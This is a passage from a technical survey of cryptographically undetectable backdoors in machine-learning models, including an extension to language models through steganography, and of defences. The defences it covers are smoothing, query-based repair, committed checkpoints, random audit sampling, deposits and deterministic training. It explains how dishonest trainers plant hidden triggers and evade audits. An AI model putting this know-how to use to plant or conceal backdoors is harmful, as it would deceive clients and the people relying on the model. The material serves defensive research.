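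A dishonest trainer follows this procedure on the client's data but draws the $g_i$ from a different distribution. It picks a list of $d$ numbers as a secret key $k$, then draws each $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i,k\rangle$ is very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5, −1.5 or 3.5. It activates the backdoor by adding $k$ to the input.

Take a feature with $\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i=0.1$. Its value is the cosine of a tenth of a full turn, or 0.81. If $\langle g_i,k\rangle=3.5$, the altered input gives 3.6 turns, and the cosine is −0.81. The same happens to every feature, so the sum changes sign and the classifier reverses its answer, whatever output weights the training produced. (The proof assumes that the sum is never extremely close to zero.)

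The key can be sparse, meaning most of its entries are zero. For example, with 10,000 inputs, it could change 100 of them and have a total length of 20.

Why can't the client see that something is wrong with the $g_i$? Along the secret direction they bunch into thin, evenly spaced layers, for which cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". In perpendicular directions they look normal. The client would have to find the right direction among a vast number of possibilities, and the proof connects this task to a problem called continuous learning with errors, or CLWE. The solver receives pairs $(y,z)$ in which $y$ is a list of normal random numbers. Either $z$ is a random number between 0 and 1, or

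$$z=\gamma\langle y,s\rangle+e \pmod 1$$

where $s$ is a secret direction, $\gamma$ is a scale factor, $e$ is a small random error, and "mod 1" keeps only the fractional part. The task is to tell which. Keeping only the $y$ for which $z$ is near one half gives the pancakes that the trainer needs.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an efficient algorithm could detect these backdoored models. Given vectors drawn from either a normal or a pancake-shaped distribution, one could use them as the $g_i$, train the output weights on any data, and run the detector on the finished model. Its output would reveal which distribution the vectors came from, which is impossible if CLWE is hard.

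The theorem therefore applies even to a client who has all the weights, the training data and the random numbers the trainer used. A proof that the trainer ran the right algorithm on the right data would not rule out the backdoor unless the client also controlled the random numbers. The theorem holds for any method of training the output weights, including one designed to resist adversarial examples. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues conclude that a model in which every input has an adversarial example can be indistinguishable from a robust one, which is a serious obstacle to certifying robustness.

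A similar construction applies to networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Its random vectors vary slightly more along a secret sparse direction, and the proof relies on the difficulty of finding that direction, a problem known as sparse PCA.

One weakness of the Fourier backdoor is that it is easy to copy. Anyone who sees an application before and after it is altered can subtract one version from the other to get the key.

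### How far the white-box result reaches

The theorem requires a hidden layer that stays exactly as the trainer sampled it, but ordinary deep learning adjusts every layer. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether something similar could survive normal training. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out another gap: the weights of a pre-trained network follow no known distribution, so there is no obvious definition of an honest network to use in proving that a tampered one looks the same. The theorem therefore does not cover a client who orders the fine-tuning of a Llama model, though this doesn't mean a detector exists for that client.

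The backdoor is easy to implement. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built it with two standard Python libraries. Their main test model had 64 inputs, 1,200 random features and a key that changes ten inputs. At first the key reversed only 87% of predictions, because their program allowed $\langle g_i,k\rangle$ to stray too far from a half-integer. With a stricter setting, it reversed at least 99.8%. With the original setting, the backdoored model was 68.8% accurate and a clean one was 68.4% accurate.

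None of six statistical tests distinguished the backdoored model from a clean one. This is weak evidence of undetectability, because the tests measured general oddities in the weights and answers, and none was an attempt to solve CLWE. The researchers also compared two clean models with each other, which checks for false alarms but not for whether the tests would catch a backdoor. They caution that CLWE may not be hard at the small dimensions they used, at most 128 inputs.

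The same experiment also casts doubt on the key's value. When the researchers added a random "fake key" instead of the real one, the model reversed its answer 49% of the time. An outsider who can query the model could therefore try random shifts until one works, which should take about two attempts. Random shifts work because the correlation between a feature's old and new values after a shift of length $\ell$ is $e^{-2\pi^2\ell^2}$, which for $\ell=1$ is already less than one in 100 million. The real key had a length of about 6.3, much longer than needed to scramble every feature.

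*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* makes this objection in general terms, arguing that someone without the key can efficiently do better than the trainer who has it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had argued that their triggers were far smaller than natural adversarial changes. The later criticism looks right for the Fourier construction. The key still lets its holder fool the model without querying it, which matters if the bank keeps the classifier private, but a clean model of this type would be nearly as easy to fool.

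### Extensions to other networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) shows that a dishonest trainer can plant a white-box undetectable and non-replicable backdoor in a general network if honest trainers also obfuscate their models. In the paper's setting, an honest company trains a model by any method and then obfuscates it to protect trade secrets. The company uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that rewrites a program so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size it came from.

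Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had doubted that obfuscating a backdoored model would be enough to hide the backdoor. The later result compares the obfuscated backdoored model with an honest model that is also obfuscated. Kalavasis and colleagues extend the idea to language models. An attacker can't hide a key in the last digits of a number in text, so they assume a steganographic method, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text.

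For now, a client can avoid this attack by refusing obfuscated models. Indistinguishability obfuscation is far too slow for real networks, so an honest trainer has no reason to use it.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* covers deep networks under three restrictions. The first layer must be a frozen random matrix $\mathbf A$ that compresses $n$ inputs to $m$ values, the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. The trainer picks a secret list $\mathbf z$ of 1s and −1s and draws $\mathbf A$ so that $\mathbf{Az}$ is almost zero. Adding $\mathbf z$ to any input then leaves the model's output almost unchanged.

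Because this backdoor preserves an answer rather than reversing one, it is much less useful for obtaining a loan. But the trainer can produce different inputs that the model barely distinguishes, which might cause false matches in a sensitive system. Nobody else can feasibly find such close pairs, and the trainer's advantage grows exponentially with $n/m$. This answers the objection to the Fourier backdoor. The paper also suggests a benign use, in which a company reveals $\mathbf z$ to prove that it trained the model.

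"Statistically" undetectable means that even unlimited computing power would not help the detector much. If the first layer compresses $n$ inputs to $m$ values, the best detector's advantage is roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 10,000 inputs and 100 values, the advantage is 0.1, so a detector facing an even mix of honest and backdoored models could be right about 55% of the time. This guarantee is weaker than the usual cryptographic standard, which requires a negligible advantage.

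| Construction | Honest training that it imitates | What the client may examine | Can others copy the trigger? | Undetectability depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any | Answers only | No | One-way functions |
| Random Fourier features | One hidden layer of fixed random features | Everything | Yes, from one example | Lattice problems |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any training followed by obfuscation | Everything | No | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation |
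| *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors* | Deep network with a frozen random first layer | Everything | Yes, from one example | No hardness assumption |

Two other papers from 2026 study image classifiers used in practice. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* applies the sparse-PCA idea to pre-trained classifiers with many layers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* hides a similar signal in a network's internal representations and claims a formal guarantee for modern architectures. In one of its tests on ResNet18, a standard classifier, the backdoored model classified 93% of triggered ship pictures as trucks, compared with 33% for a clean model.

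The backdoor also lowered overall accuracy from 94% to 91%. If honest training reliably reaches 94%, an accuracy test would distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, so the guarantee can't cover the whole trained model in that experiment. On a set of blood-cell images, accuracy stayed at 98% and the trigger worked 96% of the time.

### How safe the assumptions are

These hardness assumptions are all conjectures. The signature construction needs the weakest one, because it works with any secure signature scheme. But the trainer has to choose a scheme when it plants the backdoor, and if somebody breaks that scheme years later, the client could look for triggered inputs.

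The Fourier construction relies on the hardness of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that an efficient solution to CLWE would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in any lattice. Later work, described by Collins and colleagues, also derived the hardness of CLWE from that of ordinary learning with errors, using an argument that needs no quantum computer. Cryptographers have studied ordinary learning with errors intensively because new encryption standards rely on it, and in July 2026 *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* still treated these lattice assumptions as standard. The ReLU construction depends on a less well-supported assumption, the planted clique conjecture, which says that a large group of mutually connected points is hard to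 find in a random network.

A hardness theorem of this kind describes what happens as the dimension grows and does not guarantee hardness at any particular size. This matters especially for sparse keys, because the proven security depends on the number of inputs the key changes, not the total number of inputs. A trainer who changes fewer inputs to make the trigger less conspicuous therefore has to rely on a smaller and possibly easier problem to hide it.

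### Backdoors that resist fine-tuning

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that fine-tuning a suspect model as a precaution can fail completely. Their construction puts three identical copies of any network that answers yes or no side by side and adds a unit that outputs the majority vote. Changing any single weight can alter at most one copy's answer, so the vote stays the same. The gradient depends only on such single-weight changes, so it is zero for every weight and every loss, and gradient descent leaves the network unchanged.

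This attack would be easy to spot because the network is three times as large, with three identical blocks, and a client who tried to fine-tune it would soon notice that nothing changed. The argument also requires strict yes-or-no values inside the network, whereas most networks compute graded scores. The theorem still shows that some backdoors can survive any amount of fine-tuning.

The signature backdoor resists fine-tuning because its checking circuit stays off for every ordinary input. Further training usually leaves the circuit unchanged, like the inactive neurons in the Fine-Pruning experiments, while the rest of the network trains normally. It is not known whether the Fourier backdoor would survive if the client also trained the first layer, and Collins and colleagues did not test this.

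### Averaging over noisy inputs

The client can also leave the weights alone and change how it uses the model. In randomised smoothing, it adds random noise to an input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and averages the scores:

$$\bar h(x)=\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[h(x+\xi)\big]$$

Here the model gives a score between −1 and 1, and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. If a backdoor depends on a precise small change, the noise should drown it out. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove two bounds. For any two inputs,

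$$|\bar h(x)-\bar h(x')| \leq \frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

where $e$ is about 2.718, so a small trigger can only move the averaged score a little. This holds for every model, however malicious. The cost is accuracy. If the true score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and the inputs are spread evenly over some region, the average error rises by at most $2L\sigma\sqrt d$.

Suppose a model has 10,000 inputs, an average error of 0.1, and $L=0.001$. Smoothing with $\sigma=1$ keeps the error to at most 0.3 and prevents any trigger shorter than about 0.065 from shifting the score by more than 0.25. But the sparse Fourier key for 10,000 inputs had a length of 20. To get the same protection against that key, the client would need $\sigma$ to be about 307, which would raise the bound on the added error to about 61, on a scale that runs only from −1 to 1.

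The loss may be smaller in practice, and the client can measure it by testing the smoothed model on held-out data. Smoothing also takes computation. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 runs of the model are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

The client must choose $\sigma$ without knowing the size of the trigger. A trainer who learns or guesses $\sigma$ can design the backdoor around a larger trigger, or protect the signature in the input with an error-correcting code so that it survives the noise. Smoothing gives no useful guarantee against large triggers such as stickers.

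*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a further problem using the example of a tax authority that buys a fraud detector. The trainer has a secret list of favoured people, and the model clears their returns. If it also clears every slightly altered version of those returns, averaging over the alterations does not change the result. The two bounds still hold, but they limit only the average error and the difference between answers for neighbouring inputs, so neither ensures that the answer is right for a person the trainer has chosen.

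### Repair that uses distant inputs

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore query the model far from the suspicious input. The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. For example, suppose a program for adding numbers fails on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, the user picks a random number $u$, asks for $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then asks for the sum of the two answers. All three answers are right at least 55% of the time, so after many repetitions the most common result is almost certainly correct, even if the user doesn't know where the program fails.

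The same trick works for a model if the true answers have a suitable pattern. Suppose house prices are close to a linear function of $n$ features, and the client suspects that its valuation model overprices one particular house. The client draws two random points on a straight line through that house, chosen so that each point on its own is uniformly distributed over all possible houses. The trainer may have corrupted the model around the suspect house, but a model with good average accuracy is almost always right at the two random points. The client uses the line through the two valuations to estimate the price of the suspect house, repeats this with other lines, and takes the median of the estimates.

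The number of queries does not depend on $n$, and the client needs labelled examples only to check the model's accuracy beforehand. But extending a line magnifies errors. With 100 features, the basic version of the theorem guarantees a valuation within €10,000 only if the original model is within €5 of the truth for nearly all houses. A refined version, which assumes that the noise in real prices is harmless, reduces the magnification somewhat. The magnification is much worse for curves of higher degree.

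The client can clean a whole model at once if the model's inputs are yes-or-no values and the true rule is close to a sum of a few parities with large weights. A parity depends only on whether an odd or even number of certain inputs are "yes", and shallow decision trees are sums of this kind. The client queries the suspect model to find which parities matter, then estimates their weights from its own labelled data. Any sufficiently accurate model gives the same parities, so a dishonest trainer has practically no influence on the cleaned model.

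For decision trees whose depth grows with the logarithm of the number of input variables, this is faster than any known way of learning the rule from random examples. The accuracy requirement is again severe. With 1,024 variables and a tree ten questions deep, the original model can be wrong on at most about one case in 38 million, so a loan classifier that is right 94% of the time is far too inaccurate.

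These guarantees hold even if nobody could detect the backdoor, and they assume nothing about the trainer that the client can't check. The client does have to assume that the true answers follow the right kind of pattern and that the inputs are evenly distributed. Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that if the method had to work for every data distribution, querying the suspect model would be essentially no better than learning from fresh examples, so the client might as well train its own model. They regard their results as preliminary evidence that similar repairs could work for real systems. Nobody has yet identified a pattern in the correct answers to a language model's prompts that would allow such a repair.

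## Specifying a job so that it can be checked

A client who can't find or remove a backdoor in the finished model can still check how the trainer produced the model. To do this, someone repeats part of the run and compares the result with the trainer's checkpoints. This works only if each training step has one correct result, apart from small numerical differences, so the client has to specify in advance everything that could change the weights.

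### What to fix before training starts

| What the client fixes | What the client can't check without it |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the data | Whether the trainer added, removed or relabelled examples |
| Order of the examples, including repeats | Whether the trainer picked batches that plant a backdoor using clean examples |
| Starting weights | Whether the run began from a doctored model |
| Random seeds | Whether the random numbers were random or chosen by the trainer |
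| Code, settings and library versions | Whether the trainer changed the loss or learning rate, and whether a mismatch means cheating or a software update |
| Numerical precision | Whether the trainer used cheaper arithmetic than agreed |
| Checkpoint interval | Any part of the run, unless the auditor starts again from the beginning |
| Right to audit | Anything that requires the trainer's cooperation |

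Some of these items are easy to specify incompletely. If the trainer cleans and reformats the data first, a hash of the raw data doesn't establish what the model was trained on. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the trainer therefore commits to hashes of the preprocessing code as well as the examples. A seed must also be accompanied by the software that turns it into random numbers. Srivastava and colleagues found that a standard PyTorch routine gave different numbers for long inputs even with the same seed, and had to write their own replacement for one part of the training. Each checkpoint must also include the optimiser's running averages.

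Frequent checkpoints let an auditor repeat shorter stretches of training, but they take more storage. For a million-step job that trains 25 million of a language model's weights, Su and colleagues estimate that saving every step would take about 100 terabytes, and saving every 2,000 steps about 50 gigabytes.

The contract's audit clause should set a deadline for the trainer to respond and a penalty for missing it. In Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, a trainer fails the audit if it doesn't hand over a requested value in time. The contract should also say who may see the data and the trainer's code. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which is about verifying compliance with rules on large training runs, proposes running the check on a cluster that both sides trust, so that the trainer doesn't have to reveal its data, weights or code to the other side.

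### Commitments and Merkle trees

A cryptographic hash function $H$ turns a file of any size into a short string, 32 bytes long for the common function SHA-256. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same hash. A trainer who sends the client the hash of a checkpoint can therefore keep the checkpoint, but can't later pass off a different file as the original. Cryptographers call this a binding commitment. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) also requires the commitment to be hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the file's contents. If someone might guess the file, the trainer should add a long random number before hashing, since otherwise anyone could hash their guesses and compare them with the commitment.

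A Merkle tree combines many hashes into one. Suppose a short run has four checkpoints, from the starting weights $C_0$ to the finished model $C_3$. The trainer computes $h_i = H(C_i)$ for each and then combines the hashes in pairs:

$$h_{01}=H(h_0\,\|\,h_1),\qquad h_{23}=H(h_2\,\|\,h_3),\qquad R=H(h_{01}\,\|\,h_{23})$$

where $\|$ means joining two strings end to end. The trainer sends the client only the root $R$. If the client later asks for $C_2$, the trainer sends that checkpoint with $h_3$ and $h_{01}$. The client hashes $C_2$ to get $h_2$, combines it with $h_3$ to get $h_{23}$, combines $h_{01}$ with that, and compares the result with $R$. A substitute for $C_2$ would give a different root. With a million checkpoints, the trainer would have to send just 20 hashes along with the one requested.

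The commitment proves only that the trainer hasn't changed its account of the run, and that account may have been false from the start. Su and colleagues also require the first checkpoint to match the agreed starting model and the last to match the delivered one. Otherwise a trainer could commit to an honest run and deliver a model from a different one. Neighbouring stretches share a checkpoint, so the trainer can't tamper with the weights between them.

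### Why the trainer must commit first

If the client announces before training that it will check stretches 4 and 19, the trainer can do those two honestly and plant a backdoor in stretch 30. Announcing the choice after training but before the trainer commits is hardly better, because the trainer can take its checkpoint from the start of stretch 4, train honestly from there, and present the result as the end of that stretch.

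The client should therefore receive the root first and then draw the stretches at random. If several parties rely on the audit, they may want a draw that nobody controls. Su and colleagues compute such a draw from the trainer's commitments and a public random value that appears only after the commitments are made. If the draw depended on the commitments alone, a trainer could change an insignificant digit in one checkpoint, compute the new root, see which stretches it selected, and repeat until the draw missed the tampering. Even if each draw had a 96% chance of catching the trainer, this would take only about 25 attempts on average.

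### A separate rule for randomness

If an auditor repeats a training run with the trainer's own random numbers, the rerun reproduces any backdoor hidden in those numbers. With the random-feature backdoor of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, for example, the rerun would match perfectly, and the auditor couldn't tell the tampered numbers from random ones. For ordinary networks, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that statistical checks on starting weights are loose enough for an attacker to exploit.

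Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues list three remedies. The simplest is for the client to supply the random numbers as part of the job. In practice, it can send a short seed and name the generator that expands it. This adds almost no work and protects a client that trusts its own random numbers. If the trainer also supplies some of the data, the client should collect hashes of the data before it reveals the seed. Otherwise, a trainer who knows the starting weights and the data order in advance could design examples to push the weights in a chosen direction.

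Alternatively, the trainer proves that it sampled the numbers properly. Choi and colleagues come close to this by deriving the seed from the data:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1)\,\|\,H(d_2)\,\|\cdots\|\,H(d_a)\,\|\,s_{rand}\big)$$

Here $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the training examples, and $s_{rand}$ is a 32-bit number that the trainer picks. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples, and changing one bit of one example changes both completely. Anyone with the hashes can recompute the seed. But the trainer can still try about 4.3 billion values of $s_{rand}$ and keep one it likes. That is far too few to produce an arbitrary set of starting weights, but it might be enough to get a convenient last batch. The client can remove this freedom by choosing $s_{rand}$ itself once the data are fixed.

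A trainer who wants to keep the order of training examples secret needs a cryptographic proof. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* offers a choice between a shared public seed, from which anyone can recompute the batches, and hidden batches with a proof that every example belongs to the committed dataset. With that proof alone, the trainer could still hand-pick the order, so a client worried about reordering also needs proof of how the batches were drawn.

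In the third remedy, several parties generate the randomness together. Suppose three servers need a random number from 0 to 99. Each secretly picks a number and publishes a commitment to it. Once all three commitments are public, they reveal their numbers, add them up and keep the last two digits. If even one server picked at random, the result is random whatever the other two did, because they had to commit before seeing its number. A server can block an unfavourable result by refusing to reveal its number, so the rules should treat refusal as cheating. This takes more organisation than using a seed from the client, but it also protects the model's later users against a client who might rig the seed.

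All three remedies assume that the client knows which computation it wants. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues regard the problem as considerably harder when the trainer also contributes expertise.

### How many stretches to check

Suppose the run has $K$ stretches, the trainer corrupted $b$ of them, and the client checks $q$ different ones at random. There are $\binom{K}{q}$ equally likely selections, and $\binom{K-b}{q}$ of them contain only honest stretches. The chance of selecting at least one corrupted stretch is therefore

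$$P = 1-\frac{\binom{K-b}{q}}{\binom{K}{q}}$$

Jia and colleagues give an example in which an image classifier's training run consists of 45 stretches of 2,000 steps. For $K=45$, the formula gives:

| Stretches checked | One corrupted | Five corrupted | 22 corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11% | 46% | 97% |
| 10 | 22% | 73% | more than 99.9% |
| 20 | 44% | 96% | more than 99.9% |
| 43 | 96% | 100% | 100% |

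If only one stretch is corrupted, the formula reduces to $q/K$, the share of the run that the client repeats. To catch that stretch with 95% probability, the client has to check 43 of the 45 stretches, which takes almost as much computation as repeating the whole run.

Dividing the run into shorter stretches makes long attacks easier to catch, though it doesn't help against a trainer who needs only one step, because the chance of repeating that step is still the share of the run that the client repeats. If the trainer tampers with 10,000 consecutive steps, the tampering fills five of the 45 stretches, and repeating a ninth of the run catches it 46% of the time. With stretches of 200 steps, the same tampering fills 50 of 450, and repeating the same share of the run catches it more than 99% of the time. The shorter stretches require ten times as many checkpoints.

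The client can also use other evidence, such as unusually large weight changes, to choose which stretches of training to repeat. Choi and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model and secretly added data to one of 18 stretches. The weights changed unusually far in that stretch, so the auditor could tell where to look. But they acknowledge that a modest addition in a few stretches would escape both this test and a check of a small random sample of stretches, and that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors.

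These probabilities assume that repeating a corrupted stretch always exposes it and that an honest stretch always passes. As Su and colleagues note, the formula also gives the risk of rejecting an honest trainer. If hardware differences would make one of 45 honest stretches fail, a client who checks 43 of them will reject an honest trainer 96% of the time. A client who wants to check more of the run therefore needs a comparison with fewer false alarms.

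### Is one stretch enough for a lasting backdoor?

One stretch of training is enough to plant a backdoor, since the reordering attack of Shumailov and colleagues typically took three to five batches. It may be harder to keep the backdoor in place through the honest training that follows. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) measures how many later updates a backdoor survives, and reports that three common image backdoors gradually weakened as the models learned new clean data. Jia and colleagues likewise found that a backdoor planted only at the start of training disappeared from their image classifier.

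In *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) turn this forgetting into a defence. The model owner assigns each step to one of several trainers at random, checks about 10% of the steps, and penalises trainers it catches cheating when scheduling later steps. In their experiments, this strongly suppressed backdoors without reducing the model's accuracy. The defence depends on dishonest trainers not knowing when they will get a turn or when training will end, whereas a single hired trainer performs every step and can choose when to cheat.

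A trainer who knows when training will end can insert a backdoor in the last stretch, so that no honest training follows to wear it away. A full specification normally includes the number of steps, which reveals the end point. Jia and colleagues avoid this problem by sending the job one stretch at a time, so the trainer doesn't know which is the last. A client who sends the whole job at once should always check the final stretch, which also catches edits to the finished weights, and should check the stretches just before it more often than the rest.

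A client also can't rely on later training to make the model forget a skilled attacker's backdoor. The hand-edited backdoors of Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, for example, barely change during later training on clean data. A client who fears that kind of attacker has to assume that one corrupted stretch of training, at any point, is enough to leave a backdoor in the final model.

### Deposits and penalties

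A check that will probably miss the tampering can still deter it if the penalty is large enough. Let $R$ now be the payment for the job, $L$ the deposit that a trainer loses if it fails the audit, $p$ the chance of catching a cheat and $\eta$ the chance of wrongly rejecting an honest trainer. Cheating saves the trainer $S$ in computing costs and brings an outside gain $V$ if the client accepts the model. In the model of Su and colleagues, honest work pays better if

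$$(p-\eta)(R+L) > S+(1-p)V$$

Suppose a bank pays €10,000 for a run of 45 stretches, checks five of them, and wrongly rejects honest work 0.5% of the time. Doing the whole run honestly costs the trainer €8,000. A trainer who fakes 22 stretches saves about €3,900 but has a 97% chance of losing the payment. The expected loss is about €9,700 even without a deposit, so cheating doesn't pay.

Suppose a malicious trainer corrupts one stretch to plant a backdoor worth €1 million. The trainer saves nothing by doing this, and $p$ is only 11%. To deter it, the bank would need a deposit of about €8.4 million, which no trainer would put down for a €10,000 job. Checking 43 stretches would reduce the deposit to about €37,000 if the false-alarm rate stayed the same.

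Published deposits are much smaller. For their million-step job, Su and colleagues calculate $2,436 if the committee checks 1% of the stretches, $493 for 5% and $256 for 10%. Each figure equals the committee's fee plus about $24 divided by the share checked, and $24 is close to the cost of the training. These deposits would deter a lazy trainer but not one planting a valuable backdoor.

Other payment schemes also start with the lazy trainer. *SEDULity* (2025), a blockchain design that rewards useful training, models a cheat as someone who skips stages and saves the cost of running them. *TAO* (2025), a scheme for checking neural-network computations, distinguishes cheating to save money, such as running a smaller model, from targeted manipulation, and assigns each a separate cost. It also requires a deposit from anyone who challenges a result, to make baseless accusations unprofitable.

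All these calculations assume that whoever decides to cheat also bears the loss. A rogue employee who plants a backdoor may collect the gain while the employer forfeits the deposit. The deposit still gives the employer a reason to supervise its staff, and the client can make supervision easier by requiring more than one person to approve any change to the job.

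## Why honest runs differ and how to make them identical

Two honest parties can run the same training job and get different weights. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA graphics card, using the same software version, random seed and deterministic settings. Runs on the same type of card matched exactly, but runs on different types gave different models. A difference in one weight's last digit changes the hash, so an auditor who compares hashes can't tell a hardware difference from tampering.

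### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store a model's numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation with a limited number of digits. The common 32-bit format has 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Neighbouring numbers in this format are about 0.0000001 apart just above 1 and 8 apart around 100 million. After each operation, the computer rounds the result to the nearest number the format can hold.

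The order of a sum can therefore change its result:

$$(10^8 - 10^8) + 1 = 1 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 10^8 + (-10^8 + 1) = 0$$

In the second calculation, the computer first has to store −99,999,999. The nearest number it can store is −100,000,000, so the 1 is lost before the last addition.

Training consists largely of such sums. Each output of a typical layer in a large model is the sum of thousands of products, and a graphics processor (GPU) splits the work among many cores. The three types of card that Srivastava and colleagues tested have 3,840, 4,352 and 10,752 cores, so the software divides the sums differently on each type to keep its cores busy. Delays in fetching numbers from memory also affect the order of addition. In some programs, each group of cores adds its partial sum to a running total as soon as it finishes, so the order can change even between two runs on the same card.

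Software libraries contain several kernels (small programs that run on the GPU) for each operation and choose one to suit the chip and the size of the matrices. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that two chip designs are not guaranteed to use the same kernel.

Even a single instruction can give different results. Modern NVIDIA GPUs multiply matrices in special circuits called Tensor Cores, and Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, report that these circuits' results vary between generations. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example with 16-bit inputs:

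$$65504\times 1 + 1\times 0.001 - 65504\times 1 + 1\times 0.001$$

The correct answer is 0.002. An A100 GPU returns 0.0020, and an L40S returns 0. (Badash and colleagues also report that the two generations' Tensor Cores have the same structure, so the cause of this particular difference is unclear.)

### How small differences grow

During training, a difference in one weight's last digit slightly changes the next gradients, which change many other weights. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) describes training as extremely sensitive to such differences. In experiments by Srivastava and colleagues, the distance between weights trained on two types of GPU kept growing during training.

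*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, once on an AMD GPU and once on an NVIDIA GPU, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. With software built on the vendors' own kernels, the losses differed from the first step. Over 200 steps, the median difference was 0.75% on web text and 1.19% on code, and the largest differences were 13% and 20%.

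These runs used 4-bit numbers, which make training especially sensitive. Rhyner and colleagues found that splitting a model across four GPUs instead of two changed 18 times as many of its predicted words or word fragments with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

Two honest runs can produce models that are about equally accurate overall, even if they answer some questions differently. Hardware nondeterminism may therefore reduce the model's quality very little, but it deprives the client of a simple way to check the work.

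### Repeating the run on the same chips

Training software usually has settings that make a run repeatable on one type of chip. *AMD's Determinism and reproducibility* distinguishes between fixing the random seeds, which adds little overhead, and a stricter mode meant to produce bit-for-bit identical results. *vLLM's Reproducibility*, a guide for one training system, tells users to remove a fast attention routine, turn on deterministic mode, and fix the method GPUs use to combine their results.

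Deterministic training can add little overhead. Rhyner and colleagues cite a figure of 2% for the deterministic mode of Megatron Core, NVIDIA's software for training large models. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software of DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, as deterministic from end to end.

These settings don't make different types of chip produce identical results, and they may not help if the number of chips changes. Rhyner and colleagues moved a 4-bit training run from one GPU to four of the same type after 40 steps. Its loss differed from the original run's at the next step, and the difference later reached 4.2%. A run that they stopped and resumed on one GPU matched the original exactly, so the interruption did not cause the difference.

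For many clients, the cheapest solution is to specify the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and how the work is divided between them, then have the auditor rent the same equipment. This is practical for a job on a standard cloud machine, but less so in an open market of very different machines, or years later, when that GPU may be hard to rent.

### Logging the trainer's rounding choices

Srivastava and colleagues let the auditor use a different type of GPU from the trainer's. The trainer computes each layer in 64-bit arithmetic and then rounds the results to 32 bits. Differences between GPUs normally affect only the last few digits of a 64-bit number, so rounding usually removes them.

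Rounding fails to make two results identical when they fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. Suppose a format can hold only 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and so on, so the boundary between the first two values is 1.005. If the trainer's GPU computes 1.0050001 and the auditor's computes 1.0049999, the trainer rounds up to 1.01 and the auditor rounds down to 1.00, which turns a difference of 0.0000002 into one of 0.01.

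The trainer therefore keeps a log of its rounding choices for the auditor to copy. But copying every choice would create new errors. Suppose the trainer gets 1.0000001 and the auditor gets 0.9999999. To two decimal places, both round to 1.00, but the trainer rounds down and the auditor rounds up. If the auditor copied the trainer and rounded down, it would get 0.99.

To avoid this, the trainer logs a direction only if the result $x$ is far enough from the rounded value $\mathrm{rnd}(x)$:

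$$\text{log entry}=\begin{cases}\text{down} & \text{if } x-\mathrm{rnd}(x)>\tau\\ \text{up} & \text{if } \mathrm{rnd}(x)-x>\tau\\ \text{ignore} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the example, a threshold $\tau$ of 0.0025 works as long as the two GPUs' results differ by less than 0.0025. A higher threshold produces more "ignore" entries, which makes the log easier to compress, but it allows only smaller differences near the boundary.

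Srivastava and colleagues chose thresholds by running layers on different GPUs and collecting the results that rounded differently. For convolutions, the image filters in a vision model, the threshold was about 0.31 of the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers. For layers that only rescale their inputs, it was almost half the gap, the highest possible value. Gensyn objects that nothing guarantees the differences will stay small enough. A larger difference could make an honest trainer fail the audit.

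The tests covered training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million, on all three types of card. With the logs, every pairing of trainer and auditor produced identical weights, which rounding without the logs did not achieve.

Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as without rounding and logging, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. These figures probably leave out the extra time for the 64-bit arithmetic itself, which could be large because all three cards do 64-bit arithmetic many times more slowly than 32-bit arithmetic.

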